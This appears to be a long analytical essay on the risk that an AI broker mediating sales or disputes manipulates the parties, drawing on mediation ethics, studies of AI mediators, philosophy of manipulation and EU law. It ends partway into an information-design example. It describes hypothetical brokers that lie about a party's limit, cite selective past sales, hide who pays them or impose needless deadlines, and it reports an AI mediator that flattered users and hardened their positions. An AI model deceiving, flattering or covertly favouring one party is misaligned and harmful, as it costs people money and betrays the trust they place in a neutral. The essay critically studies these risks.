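# Manipulation risk when a better informed AI brokers agreements between people

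## What an AI broker does and why it knows more than the parties

An AI broker is an AI system that helps two or more people reach an agreement, for example on the price of a used car, a disputed refund or the division of chores in a shared flat. It may carry messages between them, question each of them in private, or propose terms. Human mediators have long done this work, and most of the vocabulary and many of the rules come from them, but an AI broker can know more than a human mediator. If it has talked to both sides and holds the records of thousands of similar deals, it can often tell which terms each side would accept, while each side knows only its own mind. The broker needs this knowledge to be useful, but it can also use it to steer, which means moving the outcome towards a result that it prefers, or that the party who deploys or pays for it prefers, perhaps without the other party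 ever noticing.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have only the price left to settle. The seller will take no less than 80, and the buyer will pay no more than 120. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept before walking away. In the standard version of this bargaining game, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses to study AI bargainers, both parties see the item, past prices and every offer, but neither sees the other's reservation price.

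At any price p between the two limits, the seller gains p − 80 and the buyer gains 120 − p. These gains always add up to 40, which is the surplus, and the price determines only how it is split. At 82 the seller gains 2 and the buyer 38, and at 118 the shares are reversed. Both parties do better at either price than with no deal, so a broker who knew both limits could propose either one and have it accepted.

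People turn down lopsided offers when they can see that they are lopsided, but here they can't. A buyer who hears "118" knows that it leaves him 2, but for all he knows the seller's limit is 115 and she gains only 3. Two people bargaining without help would probably end nearer the middle. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators bargained over a range that began at $225,000 and settled at its midpoint, $230,000. The midpoint in the sale above is 100, so by this rough comparison a broker who gets 118 accepted has moved 18 from the buyer to the seller.

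### Mediators, representatives and arbitrators

The broker in this sale is a mediator. The *Notes on Mediation* from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) describe a mediator as a third party who helps the parties communicate, may recommend terms if they ask, and has no authority to impose a solution. An arbitrator does have that authority, and can hear both sides and bind them to a price of 105. A representative bargains for one party only, so a seller's representative who gets 118 has done the job well. A mediator who arrives at 118 would need to explain why the price favors the seller.

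When people do these jobs, rules often keep them separate. UNCITRAL notes that many jurisdictions do not let a mediator later arbitrate the same dispute unless the parties agree. Laws and mediation rules also often forbid the mediator to represent a party in proceedings about that dispute. The roles are easier to blur in software, because one language model can fill any of the three, depending on instructions that the parties may never see. An AI representative can also be more or less involved in the negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an AI that advises a negotiator, one that coaches, and one that bargains in the person's place.

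Mediators learn about limits largely in caucus, a private talk with one party. UNCITRAL considers these talks useful if the mediator treats the parties fairly and tells the other side that a private talk is taking place. The mediator must not pass on anything a party asks to keep confidential. That rule covers only disclosure, so the broker in the example can keep both limits secret and still use them to pick 118.

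### Where the broker's knowledge comes from

The most obvious way a broker comes to know more than the parties is that each tells it things in confidence. If a seller admits that she would go down to 80 and a buyer admits that he would go up to 120, the broker knows both limits, while each party knows only their own. Human mediators hear such confidences too, but they often have less time to listen. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive talks before the first session in civil cases, and 61% in family cases. An AI broker can hold those talks with every party at once and at little cost. It is not settled whether people also tell an AI more than they would tell a human. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), which tested a confidential AI intermediary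 on pairs trading a web domain, cites one study in which people disclosed more when they believed their interviewer was an AI, and another that found no real difference.

An AI broker can also learn from past deals. An experienced mediator remembers how earlier cases went, and UNCITRAL lists expertise in the subject among the things to consider when choosing one. But a person remembers perhaps a few hundred cases, while a platform can keep every offer and closing price it has handled. If buyers who opened at 90 and replied within a minute have mostly ended up paying more than 110, the broker can make a fair guess at the limit of a new buyer who does the same, before that buyer has confided anything. Published tests of this are hard to find. The closest is a system that Branting and colleagues trained on old messages from an online dispute court. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef,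 2023) describes it among earlier work. The system identified conversations that needed a human at once and suggested standard replies, but it was not built to estimate what a party would pay.

Every proposal, acceptance or rejection also reveals part of what a negotiator privately values, as *Choose Your Agent* points out. Wording can reveal more. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, instructs the agent to infer the other side's hidden limit from the sequence of prices and the language around them. In *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 extracted each party's stance on each topic from the text of simulated negotiations, and human annotators who checked 200 of these readings judged 83.5% of them correct. In a harder test, Bergen and Kraus compared an AI with professional mediators, and the AI made smaller errors (discussed further below). Human mediators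 read people too, and when they meet the parties in person they can also use their faces and voices.

An AI that knows what somebody wants may still fail to profit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents bargain over a car with ten terms to settle, from price to warranty. They gave one agent, both or neither a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The agents that received it described those priorities accurately and early in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it, because the informed seller often accommodated the buyer. This is only slightly reassuring. The models were Qwen3-235B and, in a replication, DeepSeek-R1, both well behind the best of late 2026. They were also acting as representatives, who must win concessions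 over many turns. A mediator who wants to exploit what it knows has an easier task, because one well-chosen proposal may be enough.

The last source is a better forecast of what happens without a deal. The seller's 80 depends on what she expects if the talks fail, such as finding another buyer or having the item sit unsold for months. Negotiators call the best of these prospects the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and Westermann and colleagues mention several earlier proposals for displaying it to people while they negotiate. Human mediators do something similar. UNCITRAL says their role includes helping the parties assess how credible their positions are, and expects the process to produce a solid understanding of the possible outcomes. An AI broker with good data on outcomes might do this better than most people, though that too remains largely untested.

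The other three sources help the broker find the 80 and the 120, but only a forecast can change them. If the broker tells the seller that nobody else will offer more than 70, she may settle for 72. If it tells her that another buyer would pay 100, she will no longer accept 82. An accurate forecast helps her decide and a slanted one costs her money, but she will have trouble telling them apart.

### Why people want such a broker

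The parties could avoid all this by dealing directly, but then each would hold back information, because candour benefits both sides while only the candid party risks being exploited. Yang and Nyarko summarise the classic result for price bargaining, which is that buyers understate what the item is worth to them and sellers overstate it. A sale that would give the two sides a combined gain of 40 can then collapse because the buyer's "final" offer is 85 and the seller's "final" demand is 115.

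People miss more gains when they have more than the price to settle. Suppose delivery this week is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. Agreeing to it would raise the surplus from 40 to 48, but the parties have to discover this first. People often miss such gains even when their interests don't conflict. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to agree on it in one case out of five. Someone both sides trust with their priorities could find these gains for them.

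Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested whether an AI can do this in a heated quarrel. They recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed that the wrong one had arrived. The seller believed that the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and the apologies. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among these issues by importance, and could earn a bonus for getting what they valued most. There was no mediator in 59 disputes, a human mediator in 50 and an AI mediator in 55. The human mediators were novices from a crowdsourcing site. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to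 ten. If the rating was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote to the parties.

Hale and Gratch showed both kinds of mediator the preferences of both sides, information that the parties might otherwise have shared in confidence. The experiment therefore compares how mediators use such knowledge and does not test which kind is better at obtaining it.

The AI did a good deal more with it. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, against 7% for the novices. It also calmed people down. The share of negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before an AI intervention to 0.18 after it, and human interventions had no significant effect. (Another model, GPT-4.1, did the emotion scoring, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters even for anger.)

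The evidence on joint gains is weaker. When the two sides cared about different things, and so had the most to gain from a trade, their combined points were higher with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the result was only marginally significant (p = .056). The difference was clearer in the sellers' points (p = .04) than in the buyers' (p = .16). The parties also walked away less often with an AI mediator (47% of disputes) than with no mediator (54%) or a human one (58%), but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

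A larger limitation is that GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, with the same preferences each time. A compromise that satisfies GPT-4o may not satisfy a person who feels cheated. The novices were also easy to outperform. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that an AI mediator can soothe one human party and will propose far more trades than an untrained person.

Frequent proposals can make a mediator more useful, but they also let it steer the parties, because a mediator that proposes concrete packages at more than a third of its opportunities is writing much of the deal. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions as well as helping people talk. In 2023, Westermann and colleagues described an experimental platform on which GPT-4 drafted messages to the parties. After one draft about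 a broken camera put part of the responsibility on the packaging, they warned that a message sent automatically could take a side.

Bergen and Kraus studied an earlier stage, a party's private preparation before the negotiation, and compared their AI system with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students imagined a conflict with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked for eight to ten minutes with a chain of GPT-4o modules: one inferred the student's preferences, one conducted the conversation, one vetted each message before it was sent, and one wrote a report for a human mediator. The other eighteen talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI inferred what the students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the professionals,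 or 36% lower. The sample was small and there was only one scenario, but the finding bears directly on the information advantage, because a model that was already old by 2026 got a better picture of people's priorities from a short chat than trained mediators did.

In the same study, the AI affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, nearly twice the professionals' 18.9%. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Nobody had designed the system to harden anyone's position. In the sale, a broker that keeps telling the seller how reasonable she is might similarly push her limit up from 80 to 90. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions to make the AI challenge vague answers, and affirmation fell to 16.8% with 22 new students. The rise in trust was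 then no longer statistically significant, so people may prefer the more flattering broker. In both studies, the AI spoke to only one party and no negotiation followed.

Instead of using a broker, people might each send their own AI representative. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared that arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, in 77 simulated scenarios with a shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue of code changes before a release. Groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings. Where researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team of separate agents and 7% for a team whose members could not message each other. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's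 request about twice as often as the teams did, partly because of timing. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in a third to a half of the cases it committed before seeing the message.

Better instructions closed some of these gaps. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents told to insist on same-day appointments, act on what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call reached 95% success, against 84% for the single agent without those instructions. So the advantage of a shared agent depends on how well the separate ones are set up. The single agent also had powers that a mediator lacks, since it could act on the shared resource itself and did not need the users to accept a proposal. Paliskara and colleagues mostly scored how well the group did as a whole. In the sale, the group's total is 40 whether the price is 82 or 118, so a broker could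 get a perfect score on that measure while giving nearly everything to one side.

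## Deciding when a mediator's influence is illegitimate

A broker that gets 118 accepted in the sale has moved the price, but so has a mediator who truthfully tells the buyer that similar items sell for 118. We therefore can't tell whether anyone did wrong from how far the price moved. A usable standard has to be based on how the broker moved the price and for whose benefit. Human mediators have argued about this for decades, and their rules are the natural place to start.

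### The duties of human mediators

In the United States, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, set out a mediator's basic duties. The first is to respect self-determination, which means that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome" without coercion. The three associations accept that a mediator cannot guarantee this, but they forbid mediators to undermine it for higher fees or settlement rates. That is a warning against rewarding an AI broker for the number of deals it closes.

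Impartiality means "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", and mediators must also avoid looking partial. They have to make reasonable inquiries about conflicts of interest, including past and present relationships with the participants, and disclose any that could raise doubts about their impartiality. The mediation can then go ahead if all the parties agree, unless the conflict is serious enough to undermine the integrity of the process. The parties may pay unequal fees as long as this doesn't affect the mediator's conduct. The mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement, so a commission on the sale price would be hard to justify.

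Under the confidentiality rule, a mediator may not "directly or indirectly" convey what a party said in private without that party's consent. Suppose the broker habitually proposes a price two below the buyer's limit. A seller who knows this habit can work out from a proposal of 118 that the limit is 120, so the broker has indirectly conveyed the limit. If she doesn't know the habit, she learns much less, and the rule hardly restrains the broker.

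The Model Standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, but closely similar codes exist elsewhere. A draft code from the International Mediation Institute (IMI, 2024) lists nearly the same duties, although it would let mediators mitigate a conflict of interest instead of avoiding it.

Honesty rules are stricter for mediators than for representatives. American lawyers who negotiate for a client may understate how far the client will compromise, because everyone involved expects it. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), lawyers who mediate may not do the same. A mediator who knows that the seller would go lower may not tell the buyer that "this is the best offer the opposing party will make". The mediator may pass on the seller's claim that 118 is final, provided the buyer understands that the claim is the seller's, but may not vouch for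 it. Mediators are held to a stricter standard because people discount what an opponent tells them but are less skeptical of a neutral party.

The opinion binds only lawyers, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI broker, because people may assume it has no stake in the outcome. In *The Role of AI in Mediation*, South (2025) writes that settlement ideas from an AI "are perceived as neutral". He counts this as a benefit, since such ideas can get talks moving. People would trust an AI broker's proposal of 118 in the same way.

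The rules for human mediators fit software badly where they depend on what the mediator knows. They forbid a mediator to knowingly misrepresent facts, and they require disclosure of conflicts of interest that the mediator reasonably knows about. A language model can produce a false statement when there is no clear sense in which it knew the statement was false. It also has no information about who pays for it unless someone provides it. The company that operates the broker does know who pays, so the duties to inquire and disclose make sense only if they fall on the company.

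### What the AI guidelines add

The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (June 2025) list useful applications, then risks and ways to manage them, and end with a sample statement for telling participants which AI tools are in use. In that statement, the user also confirms that nobody will treat the AI's output as the final authority. McLaughlin (2026), in *AI and Mediation*, calls the guidelines the first instrument dedicated to the subject and notes that they are voluntary. According to *AI in Mediation. The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, their safeguards concern party autonomy, confidentiality, neutrality and a balanced process.

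The guidelines mostly restate the older duties. They mainly add that people should know when AI is involved and should treat its output as a draft. They cover only generative systems, so a program that proposed prices by a fixed formula would fall outside them, even if its prices were always close to the most the buyer would pay.

The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) followed in 2026 with their own guidance for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators. It advises them to keep humans in charge, disclose their use of AI, understand the systems they rely on and remain responsible for the decisions, according to UMass Amherst (2026), the home of NCTDR. The guidance expands on standards the two bodies issued in 2022. NCTDR's *ISO publishes new standard on ODR* reports that the International Organization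 for Standardization has adopted those standards in full as the principles of its own standard for online dispute resolution.

All these texts describe a human professional using an AI tool. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, written by a member of a committee drafting Brazilian guidelines, points out that most frameworks address judges or arbitrators, and that in mediation the human who supervises the AI is the mediator. If the AI is itself the mediator, it has no such supervisor. Slaw rates AI-generated settlement proposals as a high-risk use, and advises mediators to keep them for private preparation and never present them as neutral or fair. McLaughlin asks whether a mediator who passes on an AI's settlement structure more or less unchanged is still preparing or has begun to intervene. An AI broker that sends its own proposals to the parties is plainly intervening, and no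 professional reviews the proposals first. Its operator has to replace that review, for example with rules fixed in advance and tests of the broker's behavior.

### Facilitating and evaluating

Mediators disagree about whether they should propose terms. Leonard Riskin's *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996) maps the disagreement on a grid. One axis runs from facilitative mediators, who help the parties talk and leave the substance to them, to evaluative mediators, who assess the case, predict what a court would do and propose terms. The other runs from a narrow view of the problem, such as the price, to a broad one that includes the parties' wider needs. In the sale, a narrow facilitative broker might ask the buyer how he arrived at his offer, while a broad facilitative broker might ask what he needs the item for and learn that early delivery matters to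 him. A narrow evaluative broker might say that similar items sell for 100, and a broad evaluative broker might propose a price and delivery date together. Riskin later preferred "elicitive" and "directive" to "facilitative" and "evaluative", partly because many mediators facilitate and evaluate in the same session.

Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love argued in 1996 that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms. An assessment of the case nearly always favours one side, so a mediator who gives one stops being neutral. The parties also start trying to persuade the mediator when they should be talking to each other. Defenders of evaluation reply that nobody can make an informed choice without some idea of what will happen if they refuse to settle, and that a party without a lawyer may have no one else to ask.

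Waldman (2026) recounts in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* how American rules have moved towards the defenders. In 1999 the North Carolina courts told mediators never to express an opinion on a proposal, but the state's mediators may now do so as a last resort if a party or attorney asks. Florida lets mediators discuss the merits of a claim, and California lets them say how the law applies as long as they don't advise anyone what position to take. The American Bar Association lets a lawyer-mediator predict how a tribunal will rule, but not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest. In Waldman's example, a mediator may predict damages of $250,000 to $500,000, but may not add that the party should therefore accept a $400,000 offer.

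Waldman doubts that this distinction between information and advice still makes much difference, because the association also allows truthful information that makes the right choice obvious. Her doubt applies even more strongly to an AI broker with data on many past deals. If the broker tells the buyer that items like this one sell for 115 to 120, it has given no advice, so a ban on advice would not apply, yet he will probably pay 118. It would be more useful to ask whether the range is accurate and whether the broker would have given the seller the same one.

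An operator could avoid the problem by building a purely facilitative broker. But that would lose much of an AI mediator's usefulness, since the one in Hale and Gratch's experiment stood out mainly for proposing trades that the human novices rarely suggested.

### Neutrality and the weaker party

Some critics doubt that any mediator can be neutral, even one who never evaluates. In *Practice and Paradox* (1991), Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin studied mediation sessions and argued that the party who speaks first tends to set the terms of the discussion, so the other has to spend their time answering. A mediator can treat both parties courteously and still let this happen.

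Language models are open to a similar bias. Slaw warns that when one side's brief is more detailed or better written, an AI summary may give that side's version too much weight. A prompt that assumes one party's story is true can also produce neutral-sounding text that keeps the assumption. South is less worried, and thinks mediators can apply their training in neutral framing to their use of AI.

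The best reply to the critics is that neutrality need not mean having no effect. The Model Standards call for freedom from favouritism, and a mediator can influence both sides a great deal without favouring either. Having no effect would also be a bad aim. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains that a model trained never to change anybody's mind about politics would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their own minds. Similarly, a broker trained never to shift a reservation price would have to keep quiet about a real second buyer willing to pay 100, and the seller might then settle for 82.

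The same reasoning applies to effects measured after the fact. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with language models moved people towards voting for Biden by up to two percentage points. He doesn't treat the shift as proof of bias, because it could have come from good arguments rather than from the chatbot leaving out something important. Likewise, a price of 118 where unaided bargainers would have reached 100 is a reason to investigate the broker, but not proof of manipulation.

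A harder question is whether the mediator should help the weaker party. Lawrence Susskind argued in 1981 that mediators in environmental disputes should take responsibility for the fairness of the result, including its effects on people who are not at the table. Joseph Stulberg answered that a mediator who pursues a particular outcome gives up the neutrality that makes the parties willing to confide. The Model Standards are closer to Stulberg's position. If someone has trouble understanding the process or the options, the mediator should look for accommodations and, where appropriate, tell the parties how important it is to consult other professionals. Nothing in the standards permits the mediator to shift the terms in the weaker party's favor. Waldman, however, objects to the American Bar Association's view that a mediator helps settle a dispute regardless of where a party's interest lies.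 She had always thought of her job as helping both parties reach something better than they would get without an agreement.

Suppose the seller inherited the item and would accept 80 only because she doesn't know that such items usually fetch 100. The broker can show both parties the same list of recent sales. She will then probably raise her minimum and the buyer will lose a bargain, but neither can say the broker secretly worked against them. Now suppose the broker shows them nothing and quietly proposes 105 because its instructions favour inexperienced sellers. Its motive is better than that of a broker whose operator earns more from a high price, but the buyer can't tell the two brokers apart. So a broker can reasonably help a weaker party with information and extra time, as long as it does so openly. It should shift the price in that party's favour only under a rule that both parties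 have accepted.

Sharing information doesn't remove every imbalance. McLaughlin notes that knowing your counterpart uses AI does not give you the same capability. A broker can explain a list of past prices to the seller, but it can't make her as good at using the list as a buyer who has his own AI representative.

### Accounts of manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give another person beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own ideals. Deception is the clearest case, because the deceiver tries to produce a belief he thinks is false. On this account, an honest mistake isn't manipulation, so a broker that sincerely but wrongly forecasts a price of 118 misleads the buyer without manipulating him.

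Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A broker that floods the buyer with countdowns and flattery would be manipulative by this standard. But Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that one can also manipulate people by giving them good reasons. For example, a broker might recommend quick delivery to a buyer who would benefit from it, but do so only because the seller's side pays it for every quick delivery. The buyer weighs good reasons and weighs them well, but may still feel used when he learns why the broker gave them.

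In *Online Manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Their definition fits AI brokers well, because software can learn a great deal about one person and adapt to it unobserved. But being hidden can't be enough to make influence illegitimate. A calm tone may work without anyone noticing it, and few people would object. Some manipulation is also open, as when a relative makes you feel guilty and lets you see that they are doing it.

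Open manipulation needs an account based on weakness. Joel Rudinow, in *Manipulation* (1978), holds that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness. Marcia Baron, in *Manipulativeness* (2003), adds pressure to give in, such as wearing someone down until agreeing is easier than going on. But it is hard to say what counts as a weakness. A buyer who badly wants an item will pay more for it, but wanting it is not a defect in his thinking, and sellers commonly charge more when demand is high.

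These accounts also differ over intention. Noggle's account depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, and it is unclear how to apply that to a language model whose training rewarded it for closing deals. The people who set the reward might never have wanted it to pressure anyone. When judging a broker, it is more practical to ask how its behaviour affects the parties, and whether its operator knew or should have known about those effects. Intention then affects how much to blame the operator.

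### Can approval from both sides serve as the test?

A designer might try to avoid these debates by letting the parties decide. Stray proposes a similar approach for political questions, called maximum equal approval. An answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Surveys of both sides can measure this.

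To apply this idea to the sale, let b(x) be the share of buyers who consider a price x fair to them, and s(x) the share of sellers who do. Among the prices where b(x) = s(x), the broker should pick the one where that share is highest. If people know both limits, nearly all sellers but very few buyers will consider a price of 118 fair, so it fails. Most people in both groups might consider a price of 100 fair.

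But the parties don't know both limits, and the broker influences what they believe. If it leads the buyer to think that the seller's limit is 116, he will conclude that the surplus is 4 and that he is getting half of it. If it also leads the seller to think that the buyer would pay up to 156, she will believe that she is getting half too. Both would then report equal and maximum approval of 118 in a survey, even though the seller is getting 38 of the 40 in surplus.

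This problem is smaller for political questions, because people on each side of a public controversy usually know their own arguments and can notice when an answer leaves them out. They also have little to gain by pretending to be dissatisfied, whereas a buyer who knows that the broker is seeking his approval can withhold it until the price drops. A sale also involves only two people, so the percentages have to come from a larger group of similar buyers and sellers.

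An operator can improve the test by changing who approves and what they approve. It could show past or invented cases, with both parties' limits visible, to a panel of people who have bought and sold such things, and ask whether the broker's proposals were fair. It could also ask the parties to approve the broker's rule before they confide anything, such as proposing the midpoint between their limits. People can judge a simple rule without knowing what the broker knows, but they can't tell whether the broker follows it. A panel also can't easily judge a forecast based on thousands of deals. Approval is therefore useful evidence about whether a division is fair if the people approving have the facts, but it can't show that the broker gave the parties the facts.

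### Five acts in the sale

The table applies the accounts and the professional duties to particular acts. In each row, the broker is talking to the buyer, and both parties have told it their limits in confidence.

| What the broker does | Deception | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Exploiting weakness | Mediators' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says falsely that the seller won't go below 117 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
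| Mentions three past sales near 118 and omits nine near 100 | Wrong if meant to mislead | Unclear | Wrong | Unclear | Wrong if misleading |
| Proposes 118 without explanation | Depends on what the buyer takes it to mean | Acceptable | Wrong if it secretly uses his limit | Unclear | Wrong unless something impartial supports 118 |
| Openly gives him ten minutes to decide, for no good reason | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong if it coerces him |
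| Keeps quiet about the seller's 80 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if he knows that it keeps confidences | Acceptable | Required |

Only the false statement is wrong on every account. It gives the buyer a false belief, corrupts the facts he reasons from, works only if he doesn't notice it, and takes advantage of his trust. Honesty is therefore the least controversial requirement for a broker, and the one operators have the least excuse for not imposing.

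The selective statement is nearly as bad, even though all three sales happened. Stray points out that there are plenty of ways to deceive people using only true facts. The bypassing account has trouble explaining what is wrong here, because the buyer reasons carefully and reaches a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. The broker can't be expected to mention everything, since it may hold thousands of records. But it should mention whatever would change the conclusion its other statements invite, which clearly includes the nine omitted sales.

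The accounts differ most on the proposal of 118. The broker states nothing false, and the buyer is free to think about the price and refuse it. Calling the proposal deceptive requires arguing that a mediator implies a price is fair by proposing it. That argument is fairly strong, given what the American Bar Association writes about the trust people place in neutrals, but it depends on what this buyer believed. The duty of impartiality applies more directly. If the broker picked 118 because the seller pays the broker, it showed favouritism, whatever the buyer believed. If both parties had agreed to follow recent sales, and those average 118, the same proposal is fine. One test is whether the broker would still have proposed 118 if the buyer had been the one paying the broker.

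Disclosure changes how we should judge this act, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the broker announces that it works for the seller and will try to get her a high price, it isn't manipulating the buyer when it asks for 118. But it has become the seller's representative and should stop calling itself a mediator, and the buyer would be unwise to tell it his limit.

Whether time pressure is legitimate depends mostly on where the deadline comes from. A broker helps a buyer by telling him that another buyer will arrive at six o'clock, but deceives him if it made up the other buyer. The case in the table is harder because the ten-minute limit is real and the broker imposes it openly. The limit would be acceptable if deception and secrecy were the only tests, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. A deadline whose only purpose is to stop the buyer from thinking or asking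 a friend works against an informed choice.

The only act the professional rules require is silence about the seller's 80. This silence costs the buyer money, since he would never pay 118 if he knew, and it might count as illegitimate for that reason under a broad enough definition of hidden influence. But the buyer can accept an arrangement in which the broker keeps both sides' secrets, which also protects his own 120. The silence becomes objectionable when the broker exploits the secret it is keeping, or when the secret is about the broker itself. For example, the broker may not use the seller's confidentiality as a reason to hide who pays it.

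An AI broker manipulates the parties if it steers them by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding an interest they would want to know about. A broker that calls itself a mediator must also be impartial, and it can fail at that without manipulating anyone. Assessing partiality and manipulation separately is useful because an auditor can often show that a broker favours one side without being able to show how it persuaded the other.

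### Binding law and remedies

The Singapore Convention on Mediation is the main treaty for mediated settlements of international commercial disputes, and courts in its member states enforce such settlements under it. Article 5 lists the grounds on which a court may refuse, and two of them concern the mediator: a serious breach of the standards that apply to the mediator or the mediation, and a failure to disclose circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about the mediator's impartiality or independence. In both cases, the party resisting enforcement has to show that it would not otherwise have entered into the settlement.

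The second ground closely fits a broker that hides who pays it. The rest of the treaty fits less well. It excludes consumer, family and employment matters, and a simple sale involves no dispute to settle. It defines a mediator as a third person, and courts would have to decide whether software counts. It is also unclear which standards apply to an AI mediator, though the parties could fix that by naming some in their agreement. Refusing enforcement helps a party who has yet to perform, but it doesn't refund a buyer who has already paid 118.

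The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, which avoids the question of what a language model intends. The European Commission has issued guidelines on how it reads the prohibitions, but they are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

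The harm condition is the main obstacle to applying the ban. A buyer who pays 18 more than he might have paid has probably not suffered significant harm. The case would be stronger if the broker had talked someone into giving up a home or a large injury claim. A platform that takes a little from each of a million buyers does a lot of harm in total, but it is unclear whether the ban covers it.

The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems. These include systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). Under *Recital 61*, the dispute resolution systems qualify when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties, and purely administrative help is exempt. A clear example from the European Commission is a system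 that drafts judicial decisions. Mediation is less clear, because a signed settlement binds the parties but they produce that effect themselves by agreeing. An evaluative broker that predicts how a court would rule seems closer to the category than one that only carries messages, and a broker for ordinary sales is probably outside it.

Those high-risk rules don't yet apply, because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. So in December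 2026, a company running an AI broker in the EU has to make sure the buyer knows he is talking to a machine, but this duty doesn't require the company to tell him that the seller pays for the broker.

The buyer wants to undo the deal, and contract law in common-law countries usually lets him if a misrepresentation induced him to agree. A half-truth can count as a misrepresentation. Duress and undue influence cover some kinds of pressure. Silence is normally allowed between strangers, but a relationship of trust can create a duty to speak. Some scholars want to give digital intermediaries fiduciary duties for this reason (discussed below). A bad price is rarely enough by itself, because courts reserve unconscionability for grossly unfair bargains, usually ones where one side also had little real choice.

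These doctrines mainly concern wrongs that one party does to the other, but a mediator is a third party. Under the general American rule, a third party's lie doesn't entitle the buyer to undo the deal if the seller acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and has given value or relied on the deal. An honest seller can therefore keep the 118 that a dishonest broker got for her. The buyer has a stronger case if the seller deployed the broker herself, because he can argue that it was her agent and that its statements count as hers. If a platform runs the broker, he may have to claim against the platform, whose terms of use may limit what he can recover.

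He also has to discover that something went wrong. Waldman observes that confidentiality in mediation helps people speak frankly but also discourages discussion of the tactics mediators use. The buyer in the sale never sees what the seller told the broker. Unless someone with access to the records investigates, he will go on believing 118 was the best he could get.

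## Working out how far control of information can move a deal

Someone choosing or judging a broker can work out in advance how much the broker could cost the buyer in the sale, even though the buyer himself can't see what it did cost him. Economists call this field information design. Their basic model is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In that model, the result depends on what the broker knows and on whether the listener understands how the broker decides what to tell him.

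### A machine that may be broken

A seller offers a used machine at a fixed price of 50. It is sound with probability 0.3, in which case it is worth 100 to the buyer. Otherwise it is worth nothing to him. The seller has no use for it, so a sale is pure gain for her. Only the broker can tell whether the machine is sound, and the seller pays the broker.

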